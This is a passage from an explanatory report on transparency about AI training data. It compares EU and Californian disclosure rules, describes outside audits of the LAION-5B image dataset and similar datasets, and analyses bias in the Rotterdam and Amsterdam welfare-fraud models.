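Some of OpenAI's answers need careful reading. The template offers only "yes" and "no" for licensed data, so OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked that. On user data, it ticked "no" for conversations with the model and "yes" for its other services, which include ChatGPT. It probably answered "no" to the first because nobody outside the company had used GPT-6 Astra before its release. A ChatGPT user who read only that answer would wrongly think that OpenAI hadn't used data from ChatGPT. The collection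 period begins more than two years before OpenAI existed, so at least some of the crawled data must have come from someone else, unless the dates refer to something other than collection.

The Swiss summary also has gaps. The institute ticked "yes" for crawlers and synthetic data but provided none of the details that the template requires. In the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, the summary scores 100% for transparency about synthetic data, while OpenAI's, which names three models, scores 89%. These scores are hard to reconcile with the two summaries. The summaries do differ on public datasets, where Apertus scores 100% for usefulness and GPT-6 Astra scores 7%.

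The researchers argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) that well-funded companies should certainly be able to do what small providers had done. They are right that money is no excuse, but the Swiss institute had an easier task because it used public datasets with permissive licences and had no commercial partners or user data to describe. A company with private datasets and confidential contracts would have more to explain and would take a greater risk by disclosing it.

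### What a rightsholder can find out

Suppose a novelist posted short stories on a personal website in 2016 and took the site down in 2019. She wants to know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on them. She learns from the summary that the training data included text from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies part of the web and publishes each copy, called a crawl, as a separate dataset. Anyone can look up a web address in a particular crawl, but OpenAI doesn't state which crawls it used.

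If OpenAI used only crawls from 2023 onwards, she could rule out Common Crawl as the way it got the stories from her site, which was already gone by then. If it used one from 2018, she could look up which of her pages that crawl contains. Finding them wouldn't prove that OpenAI trained on them, because the company filtered the public datasets and removed duplicates first, but it would give her a good reason to ask. Without knowing the version, she can search every crawl from those years but can establish only that OpenAI could have used her work.

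The rest of the summary doesn't help her much. OpenAI lists no domains, and even a complete list would probably leave out a site as small as hers. She can write to OpenAI, but the AI Act doesn't require it to tell her whether it used her stories. She can complain to the AI Office that the summary is incomplete, but the office won't look for her stories in the data. The Commission refers people with disputes to mediation and the courts, where she would have to start without knowing whether OpenAI had copied her work.

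She can do more about future work. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, and because OpenAI names GPTBot, she knows which crawler to exclude. OpenAI says GPTBot is designed to obey such requests. The template provides this practical benefit only if companies name their crawlers, and in August the AI Accountability Lab found that some, including Mistral, had not.

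A ChatGPT user can likewise learn that OpenAI may train on conversations, and can follow a link to find out how to prevent it, but has no way to learn whether OpenAI used any particular conversation.

With Apertus, the novelist could download the named datasets and search them, or more realistically find a programmer to do it, since they contain trillions of words. Searching the data can reveal things that no summary would mention. The institute has published the code it used to filter text for the first version of Apertus, and promises the equivalent for version 1.5. With the datasets and the code, a programmer could check whether her stories passed the filters.

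### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022, so developers of older systems did not get the extra time that the EU allows. It requires a "high-level summary" with twelve categories of information. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, and the approximate number and types of data points. They must state whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether they bought or licensed any of it. They must also describe any cleaning and its purpose, and state when the data were collected, when they first used the data, and whether they used synthetic data.

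An honest answer on copyright would be useful, and the European template doesn't require one, but California doesn't require companies to list domains or name their crawlers. The early Californian disclosures were also vague. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's as a list of broad sources: public internet data, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Copyright holders could not learn from it whether OpenAI had used their work. *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated*, in the newsletter Model Republic, says that Anthropic's disclosure plainly failed to meet the spirit of the law, but also that the law demanded precision about some unimportant details. OpenAI's European summary has gaps, but it is more informative than these disclosures because it names a dataset, a crawler and three models.

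Companies have argued that even this much is difficult or harmful to disclose. The law firm Goodwin (2025) warned that developers who use scraped data or other people's datasets may find it practically impossible to verify licences or to tell whether the data include personal information. That may well be true, but it is also a reason to want disclosure, because a company can't assure anyone that its data are lawful without knowing what they contain.

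On 29 December 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to have AB 2013 declared unconstitutional and California permanently barred from enforcing it, as Goodwin (2026) reports. xAI argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to give up trade secrets and the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. A federal court in California ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI has appealed.

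xAI has published summaries in Europe. Its summary for Grok 4.5 scores 7% for transparency about public datasets and 0% for usefulness, so it probably disclosed few secrets. In August the AI Accountability Lab noted that, in the field on illegal content, xAI had mentioned no measures against child sexual abuse material.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 provides a rough baseline, because it appeared before California's law took effect and before the AI Office could impose fines. Wan and colleagues ranked training data among the most opaque subjects and found that companies differed most in how much they disclosed about the resources used to build their models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which is part of the index, scores OpenAI 0 on explaining how it acquired the data for its models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had written that the data came from the public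 internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers. Much the same list now appears in its disclosures under the Californian and European laws. OpenAI added some facts to the list for the European template, but it still doesn't name its partners or the websites it crawled.

### Why companies chose the data

Orr argues that better lists would not be enough, because they wouldn't explain why developers included particular data. Those decisions determine whose data a model learns from and whose interests a company protects. For example, outsiders don't know how the companies' crawlers choose which pages to fetch, and research on crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Orr adds that documents written afterwards make a messy series of decisions look orderly, which hides the points at which someone could have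 objected.

The template supports this criticism. The Commission deliberately protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", and tells providers that the field on illegal content does not cover how they select data to make a model more capable. OpenAI repeatedly says it filtered data for quality but never defines quality, so a speaker of a regional dialect can't tell whether the filter removed most of the text in that dialect. The Swiss institute explains more. It chose only data with permissive licences, prioritised legal, medical and scientific material, and says it makes its quality filters public.

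A copyright holder, however, mainly needs to know whether a company used a particular work. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares disclosures like these to nutrition labels. Someone with a nut allergy needs to know whether a biscuit contains nuts, not why the baker added them. An outsider with access to the data can also check a list of its contents, but would need the company's internal records to check its stated reasons. California already requires developers to explain how their data serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data, but the disclosures are still vague.

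Most of Orr's evidence also comes from summaries that don't properly list what the training data contains, so it can't show that a full list would fail. No large company has published one. His objection is strongest where people worry about how a model represents them or whether it leaves them out. They need to know what the company filtered out and by what standard, which even a complete list of the data it kept would not tell them.

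## Outside searches of the LAION-5B image dataset

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The non-profit organisation LAION released it in 2022 as a public counterpart to the image collections that companies keep private. No large AI company has published a full list of this kind. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that they took the links from Common Crawl, along with the text that website owners write for people who can't see the pictures. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, to discard about 90% of some 50 billion image-text pairs.

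LAION published the links and captions but not the pictures, so anyone training on the dataset has to download the images from the original websites. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that anyone can download, on parts of LAION-5B. Google used part of a smaller LAION dataset, LAION-400M, for the first version of its generator Imagen. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B only for academic research and presented its release as a chance for outsiders to audit a dataset of this size.

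### Hateful captions

*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, 2021) reported that the smaller LAION-400M dataset contained pornography, images of rape and racist slurs. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) measured how common hateful text was in samples of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. A program scored each caption for hateful language, aggression and targeting of a specific group, and the researchers flagged any caption that scored above 0.5 on at least one of the three.

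They flagged 0.298% of the captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% of those from LAION-5B. If the LAION-5B rate holds for all 2.32 billion English captions, they would flag about 8 million.

The true number could be quite different, because the program makes mistakes. The paper quotes one caption, a headline claiming that Biden's spending will go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroy American jobs. The program scored it 0.90 for hate, though many readers would call it ordinary partisan politics. Because hateful captions are so rare, even a small error rate can change the count a lot. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless caption in every thousand, those errors would account for more than 2 million of the 8 million.

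The comparison between the two datasets is more reliable, since the same program scored both. Birhane and colleagues conclude that enlarging a dataset makes it more hateful. But they also note that LAION had relaxed its rule on how closely a caption must fit its picture, so size may not be the cause.

LAION gave each picture a safety score for how explicit it was. When the researchers removed every picture above the recommended threshold, about 0.24% of the remaining captions still scored as probably hateful. Some described sexual violence against women even though the picture was harmless. A developer who relied on the safety scores would have trained on those captions without knowing it.

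### Images of child abuse

In December 2023, David Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported that LAION-5B contained links to known images of child sexual abuse. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of technology. American law did not allow his team to look at such images. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly checked digital fingerprints, which are codes computed from image files, against databases that child-protection organisations maintain. A match identifies a known image without anyone viewing it. The researchers reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may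 lawfully view the material, confirmed what it could.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008. Neither figure is an estimate for the whole dataset. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the links he checked were already dead, and guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found. A random sample would not have given a reliable total, because even if all 3,226 were genuine, 10 million links picked at random would contain only five or six of them. The search therefore had to be targeted, so nobody can scale up its result to estimate the total.

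LAION withdrew its datasets the day before the report came out. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and more from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It also removed tens of millions of other entries, which hides those links from anyone who compares the new version with an old copy. It removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information. About 5.5 billion pairs remain, and people who want them must state their affiliation and accept conditions.

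LAION goes too far when it calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands, because the figure is an upper bound only for images that the organisations already knew about and whose files matched exactly. Thiel explained to Hendrix that changing anything in a picture breaks an exact match. LAION is probably right, though, that many of the 2,236 links no longer worked.

LAION also complained that it first heard of the findings from a journalist, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because the links stayed in circulation in the meantime. But 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed the risk as early as 2021.

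Withdrawing the dataset did not affect existing copies or the models trained on them. Thiel estimated that thousands of models were derived from one of these, Stable Diffusion 1.5. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that the company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. People who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

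Outsiders can still audit the cleaned dataset, but less of it each year. For *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) tried about a million links and retrieved only 464,161 images. They found that the faces in those images were disproportionately young, white and male. One program classed 57% to 61% of the faces as male and another more than 70%, so the direction of the imbalance is clearer than its size. More than half the images were missing, so the results describe what is left of the dataset, which may differ from what Stable Diffusion was trained on in 2022.

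### Identity documents and résumés

Random samples work better for material that is less rare. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned image links that researchers released in 2023. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. In a random 0.1% of the collection, or 12.8 million entries, Hong and colleagues found images of credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

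The team counted résumés more systematically. A keyword search of a thousandth of the dataset found 3,770 candidates, of which the researchers could still download 3,634. After they discarded illegible and obviously fake documents, 805 remained. They then looked for each person online and counted a résumé only if at least three details, such as a job title or a university, matched a public profile or news story. From the 168 résumés that met this test, they estimate that the whole dataset contains about 168,000, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 to allow for chance. The true total is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and the count left out everyone without a public profile. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, the result of a background check or the birth dates of the person's children.

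CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by blurring faces automatically, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the software missed faces in at least 100 million images. The makers also warned in the datasheet that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. The audit confirmed this and showed what kind of data and roughly how much.

### Looking up your own picture

In 2022 a group of artists called Spawning opened *Have I Been Trained?*, a web page where anyone could search LAION-5B for a picture. PetaPixel's *You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI* (2022) reports that its writer found one of his published photographs there, along with others from the same shoot. The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable* describes a woman, known on Twitter as Lapine, who found a photograph that her doctor had taken in 2013. She had agreed to its use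 only in her medical file. Neither of them needed training in machine learning, and both learned more than a rightsholder can from the summaries that AI companies publish in Europe.

The search page returned similar pictures, so users had to recognise their own, and a failed search didn't prove that a picture was absent from the dataset. Stable Diffusion's developers used only parts of LAION-5B, so even a picture that was in the dataset may not have been used to train the model.

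People could also ask for their work to be left out of future training. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that users had opted out about 40,000 works through the page by March 2023, while platforms and large rightsholders had registered more than 79 million. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, promised to respect these requests when it trained version 3, but this did not cover models already in use. Getting a picture deleted from the web was harder. According to Hong and colleagues, one of LAION-5B's makers told someone who had found their medical records through the dataset that the website hosting them was responsible. LAION's search page has since gone offline.

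Measuring the whole dataset takes far more resources than searching it through a web page. The English part alone needs 6.2 terabytes of storage, and Birhane and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to analyze the images thoroughly. Confirming the presence of child abuse images requires legal authority as well as expertise and computing power. A journalist who opened the links to confirm Thiel's findings could be committing a crime, so journalists have to rely on a body that is legally allowed to look.

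### Open and closed data

LAION let outsiders search its data and had to withdraw it for eight months because of what they found, while companies that kept their data private faced no such search. A company could reasonably conclude that publishing its data brings only trouble. Thiel told Hendrix that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved in some respects but that their makers had disclosed less about their training.

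Companies also search their own training data. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a Bloomberg article in The Star, says that in 2025 Amazon sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected abuse images in its training data. Amazon removed the material before training but gave almost no information about where the images came from, and NCMEC said it could do nothing with the reports. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic told Bloomberg that they search their training data too.

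Outsiders misunderstood Amazon's reports because they had so little information about them. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how the press and lawmakers believed for six months that 380,000 reports from Amazon concerned images made by AI, when none of them did. Amazon had matched its training data against known images of real victims, and had set its threshold so cautiously that, by its own account, a high percentage of the matches were false alarms. Thiel's count of 1,008 is far smaller, but it is better evidence because an outside body checked the images.

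Birhane and colleagues argue that independent audits depend on access to the data, and that a company's audit of itself is less credible. LAION adds that openness lets a whole community find and correct faults. The case against open release is that it gives everyone the same access, including people who want to use the links to find illegal images. Hong and colleagues point out that a tool for finding your own photograph also helps a stranger gather information about you. PetaPixel reported in 2024 that Thiel said a scrape of the entire internet should have stayed within a research operation. But he told Hendrix that outsiders should be able to run searches like his on companies' data too.

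One way to do that is supervised access, in which a company keeps its data and lets approved examiners search it, much as pymetrics did with its hiring records. This suits searches for child abuse images, since only a few bodies may lawfully confirm them. It would have done little to help Lapine, because no examiner would have known to look for her photograph. A company could offer the public a search page without releasing the dataset, but users would have to trust that the page covered all the data, and strangers could still misuse the page.

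### From the data to a model's output

Finding something in a dataset doesn't show that it caused a particular output. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, says the abuse images need not have had a drastic effect, because a generator that has learned from adult sexual images and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two. Thiel thinks the abuse images likely had some influence, and is most concerned about those that appear repeatedly, which could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

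Researchers have better evidence about general patterns. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in the dataset's pictures. They then compared how often a word appeared alongside men or women with how strongly a model linked the word to either. A linear formula based on the data predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP models and Stable Diffusion. This is strong evidence that the make-up of the data influences model bias, but it is a correlation and can't explain any single picture.

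Such comparisons are also easy to get wrong. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the link between gender and occupation considerably. But captions in the training data often state a person's gender, while their prompts did not. Once they accounted for such differences, most of the exaggeration disappeared.

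The best evidence that a model learned from a particular picture is a near-copy in its output. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave Stable Diffusion and Imagen captions from the training data and got back images almost identical to the originals. Without a near-copy, an auditor would ideally retrain the model without the picture and see whether the output changed, but this requires the full training data, the code and a great deal of computing power. Lapine could try the easier test of entering her photograph's caption into Stable Diffusion. If her face came back, she would have good evidence that the model had learned from the photograph. She would learn very little if it produced a stranger's face, because a model can learn from a picture without being able to reproduce it.

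## Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The people who searched LAION-5B had its data but could rarely show how it affected a particular model. Journalists later obtained the training data, source code and finished model of a system that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Amsterdam then let the same newsroom examine its system, for which the city had chosen a kind of model that people can read directly.

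### How the journalists got Rotterdam's model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them with a machine-learning model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build, and each year it investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show bank statements, but investigators went into other people's homes, where they looked through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

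Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, says its journalists sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries for systems like this one. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues write in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that Rotterdam first sent the source code, a list of the variables, its own evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. Over a year, it sent more documents and, after months of difficult negotiations, the trained model. WIRED, which worked on the investigation, reported that the city shared the model when it faced possible court action; its story is also available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

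Rotterdam never agreed to release the training data, for privacy reasons. It sent a web page of charts instead, and the journalists found real records in the page's code. The records covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated and did not include names or postcodes. Rotterdam said this "should not have happened" and asked for the data to be deleted. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, the journalists decided to keep the records until they had published. The work took nearly two years, and its most revealing tests depended on the city's accidental disclosure, which other auditors can't count on.

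### What raised the score

Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine made up of 500 decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Each tree took a person down a path of up to nine yes-or-no questions and gave a number at the end. The model added up these numbers to produce a risk score between 0 and 1.

The trees drew on 315 variables, including age, gender, the length of the person's last relationship and 54 judgements by caseworkers, some of them about appearance. The model used caseworkers' general comments only as a record of whether a comment existed, so a note that someone was keen to achieve results had the same effect as a note that they weren't.

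Braun and colleagues tested the variables in two ways, counting anyone in the top tenth of scores as flagged. First they compared real groups, such as the men and women in the training data. Then they made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. The copies differ only in gender, so any gap between their results must come from how the model uses gender.

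| Comparison | Test | How much likelier to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Weak rather than strong Dutch | Copies | 2.2 times |
| Language requirement not passed | Real groups | Almost 2 times |
| Financial difficulties | Real groups | More than 2 times |
| Parent | Real groups | A little over 2 times |
| Woman rather than man | Copies | 1.25 times |
| Migrant mother rather than single Dutch man | Copies | More than 5 times |

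The two tests can give quite different results. When the journalists changed everyone's data to make them a parent of one child and left everything else the same, the share flagged rose only to 1.09 times the usual level. Most of the gap between real parents and other people therefore came from things that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

Age affected the score most, and changing it alone moved the average from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have matched their share of recipients, so the model ranked the youngest people based on very little data.

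### From an average man to "Sara"

The journalists also invented people and tracked their rank on the list. They started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, counting up from the least suspicious. Anyone above 27,000 was at risk of investigation. They then changed his data step by step until the profile became "Sara", a single mother struggling to pay her bills.

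| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes a woman | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Is single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Sara is now likely to be investigated. When her places in the table are converted back into scores, her money problems are the largest of the four steps, adding about 0.48 standard deviations, while becoming a woman adds about 0.41. The places seem to show that her gender mattered most and her money problems least because the journalists ranked her on a bell curve, where most people are near the middle and a small rise in score there moves someone past many others. They did not have the city's real list, so they drew 30,000 random scores from a bell curve with the average and spread that Rotterdam had given them.

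The figure for each step also depends on the order of the changes. In a model built from trees, having children may affect a woman's score more than a man's, so making the average man a father first could have given a different figure for that step. The wolf score that multiplied snow by snout had the same problem. The final rank does not depend on the order, so it is much better evidence than any of the steps.

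### What the Rotterdam tests left open

The leaked records did not include the investigations' outcomes, and the city refused to provide them. So the journalists could show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not that it was wrong about them more often. Even the outcomes might not have settled this, because the city chose some people to investigate based on anonymous tips or because they belonged to a group it was checking that year. A group that attracts more tips will have more recorded violations.

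An internal evaluation found that the model was only 50% more accurate than random selection. About 21% of randomly selected recipients had broken some rule, often by failing to report a change in their circumstances. If accuracy means the share of selected people who had broken a rule, the model's accuracy would be about 32%, and about two in three people it selected would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the proposal for model cards, called the model "essentially random guessing" after looking at one of the city's performance charts. That is a little harsh, but the city was searching people's homes on weak evidence.

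Rotterdam accepted the findings on bias and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. It had changed the choice of variables four times before it suspended the model in 2021. A companion WIRED story, republished by the Pulitzer Center, attributes the suspension to government-backed auditors, who had found that some of the data could bias the results and that citizens couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Some later accounts, including *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, credit the journalists with stopping the system, although the suspension came more than a year before their investigation appeared.

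### Amsterdam's explainable boosting machine

Amsterdam began work on its system, Smart Check, in 2019. It was meant to screen new welfare applications and pick out those an investigator should examine, a job caseworkers did at the time. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did investigate, and save €2.4 million a year.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model much smaller than Rotterdam's, with 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age. Amsterdam trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

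The model was an explainable boosting machine. This also consists of many small trees, but in its basic form each tree uses only one feature. The training program goes round the features again and again, adding a tiny correction for each. In the end all the trees for one feature add up to a single curve, which gives a number of points for every value the feature can take. To score an application, the model looks up one number on each curve and adds them to a fixed starting value:

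total = start + f₁(assets) + f₂(addresses) + … + f₁₅(last feature)

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The second line turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Amsterdam flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which corresponds to a total of about 0.24.

Suppose the starting value is −0.4, and an applicant gets 0.5 points for her assets, 0.3 for earlier benefits, 0.2 for her addresses and −0.1 for everything else. Her total is 0.5 and her score is 0.62, so the model flags her. If she had fewer addresses, and the address curve gave −0.1 instead of 0.2, her total would be 0.2 and her score 0.55, and the model would not flag her. A caseworker could explain this to her without guessing or knowing any machine learning.

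The curves of an explainable boosting machine are the model itself, unlike a heatmap, which is a separate estimate of what a model used. The score is the sum of the curves, so nobody has to test whether they are faithful. But the points usually compare an applicant with the average case in the training data, so their meaning still depends on that baseline. Developers can also add terms for pairs of features, which are harder to read. And a curve shows how the model uses someone's assets, but not whether it is right to use them.

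### What the welfare recipients objected to

Amsterdam put the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, in late 2021 the developers presented the algorithm's purpose, its data and parameters, an analysis of bias, and how it would change employees' work. Council members asked questions and then deliberated on their own.

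In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It objected to using year of birth, arguing that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It said processing so much personal data was out of proportion to the problem, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

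None of this required training in machine learning. The point about age concerned a particular input, and the developers acted on it by removing age and other variables that might discriminate. They also reduced the number of variables overall. The other objections would apply even to a perfectly accurate model, so no change to the curves could answer them. The group's advice was specific, although Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said there had been "too much emotion" in the group. The city went ahead, and two months after the group gave its advice, the city's own test found serious bias.

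### The bias tests

Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for its code and documents in January 2023, and the city provided them at once. European privacy law prevented it from sharing records of how the model had scored real applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The tests gave the journalists the number of people in each group whom the model had wrongly flagged, which Rotterdam had refused to provide.

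These are the figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model is biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant is more often a mistake. The direction reverses because investigators had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. The city admitted that such judgements were partly subjective.

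Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. A more accurate model can reduce bias on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But if groups differ in the share of their applications that need investigating, a model that wrongly flags any applications can't treat the groups equally on all four measures.

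By the city's measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Nationality was not among the model's 15 features, so the model must have relied on features associated with it. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. For example, if investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western ones, each non-Western case with a problem would count as 5/6 of a case and each one without a problem as 5/4, so that both groups total 50. The opposite weights would balance the Western cases too. The model then no longer learns to associate features typical of non-Western applicants with problems.

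On the test data, the reweighting nearly eliminated the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. However, full-time parents with nothing to investigate had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew after the reweighting.

### The pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones, which reversed the bias of the first version. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the pilot with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reported that the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that should have been flagged. The story is also available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

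The city's account differs from the journalists'. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' version of the model's performance is more convincing, because it rests on totals the city supplied, while the site gives no figures for the improvement. The city has a better case on bias. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a relative gap of 22% would give z ≈ 1.8 in the test used for American hiring data, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The real numbers may have given a clearer or less clear result.

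Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city couldn't be sure that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam defends the model as an attempt to improve a process that was already unfair. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few authorities do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, adds that the model only gave advice. One employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third decided. De Koning wanted another 12 months to refine the model, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, pointed out that stopping meant going back to the biased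 caseworkers.

That is a fair criticism of the decision, but the pilot gave little reason to prefer the model, which wrongly flagged more people in the same two groups as the caseworkers had. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the project was wrong in principle because it judged people by patterns in other people's past behaviour. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council accepted that the old process was also discriminatory, and said the council had always pointed this out.

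### What a readable model adds to a list of variables

Van Schie and colleagues argue that the biases in Rotterdam's model were predictable from its categories and the history of Dutch welfare. The Participation Council's objection to year of birth supports their argument, since the council only had to know the variable's name to object.

But a list of variables doesn't show which way each one pushes the score, or how far. Someone who saw "language spoken" on Rotterdam's list might well expect the model to flag Turkish speakers disproportionately often, but they were under-represented among those flagged. That person would probably also worry about the variable for being single, which hardly affected the score, and might overlook the length of the last relationship, which did affect it. The journalists needed the model file, the leaked data and a good deal of programming to find this out.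 With an explainable boosting machine, a welfare recipient could see much of this from 15 curves. An applicant could also check the sum behind her own score, which would make a legal right to an explanation more meaningful.

There is little evidence of lay people using the curves this way. The council's recorded objections concern the system's inputs and purpose, and the council stopped taking part after about six months, before the model was final.

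The city also couldn't have found the bias from the curves. It needed to know each applicant's nationality, which was not an input to the model, and whether the application really had something wrong with it. The reweighted model looked fair on one set of applicants and unfair on the next, though its curves were the same both times. The city couldn't decide from the curves which of the four measures to use, or whether to score welfare applicants at all.

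### Since the pilot

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. It has not given up algorithms elsewhere. In a letter to its court of audit a few weeks before the pilot was stopped, the city government wrote that doing without them entirely was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). The city also promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by 2025 had postponed it several times. It last changed Smart Check's register entry in September 2025. The entry marks the algorithm as out of use, but still describes it as treating groups more equally than staff do, and does not mention the pilot's results.

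Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) published rules for a successor that bar former members from being appointed, so the new council cannot include the people who spent months questioning the model.

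Rotterdam told the journalists in 2023 that it was designing a replacement with "maximum transparency", but declined to share the details. It is unclear whether the city ever used the replacement. Since 2022 Rotterdam has had an advisory council on algorithms, the Algoritmeadviesraad, of academic experts rather than welfare recipients.

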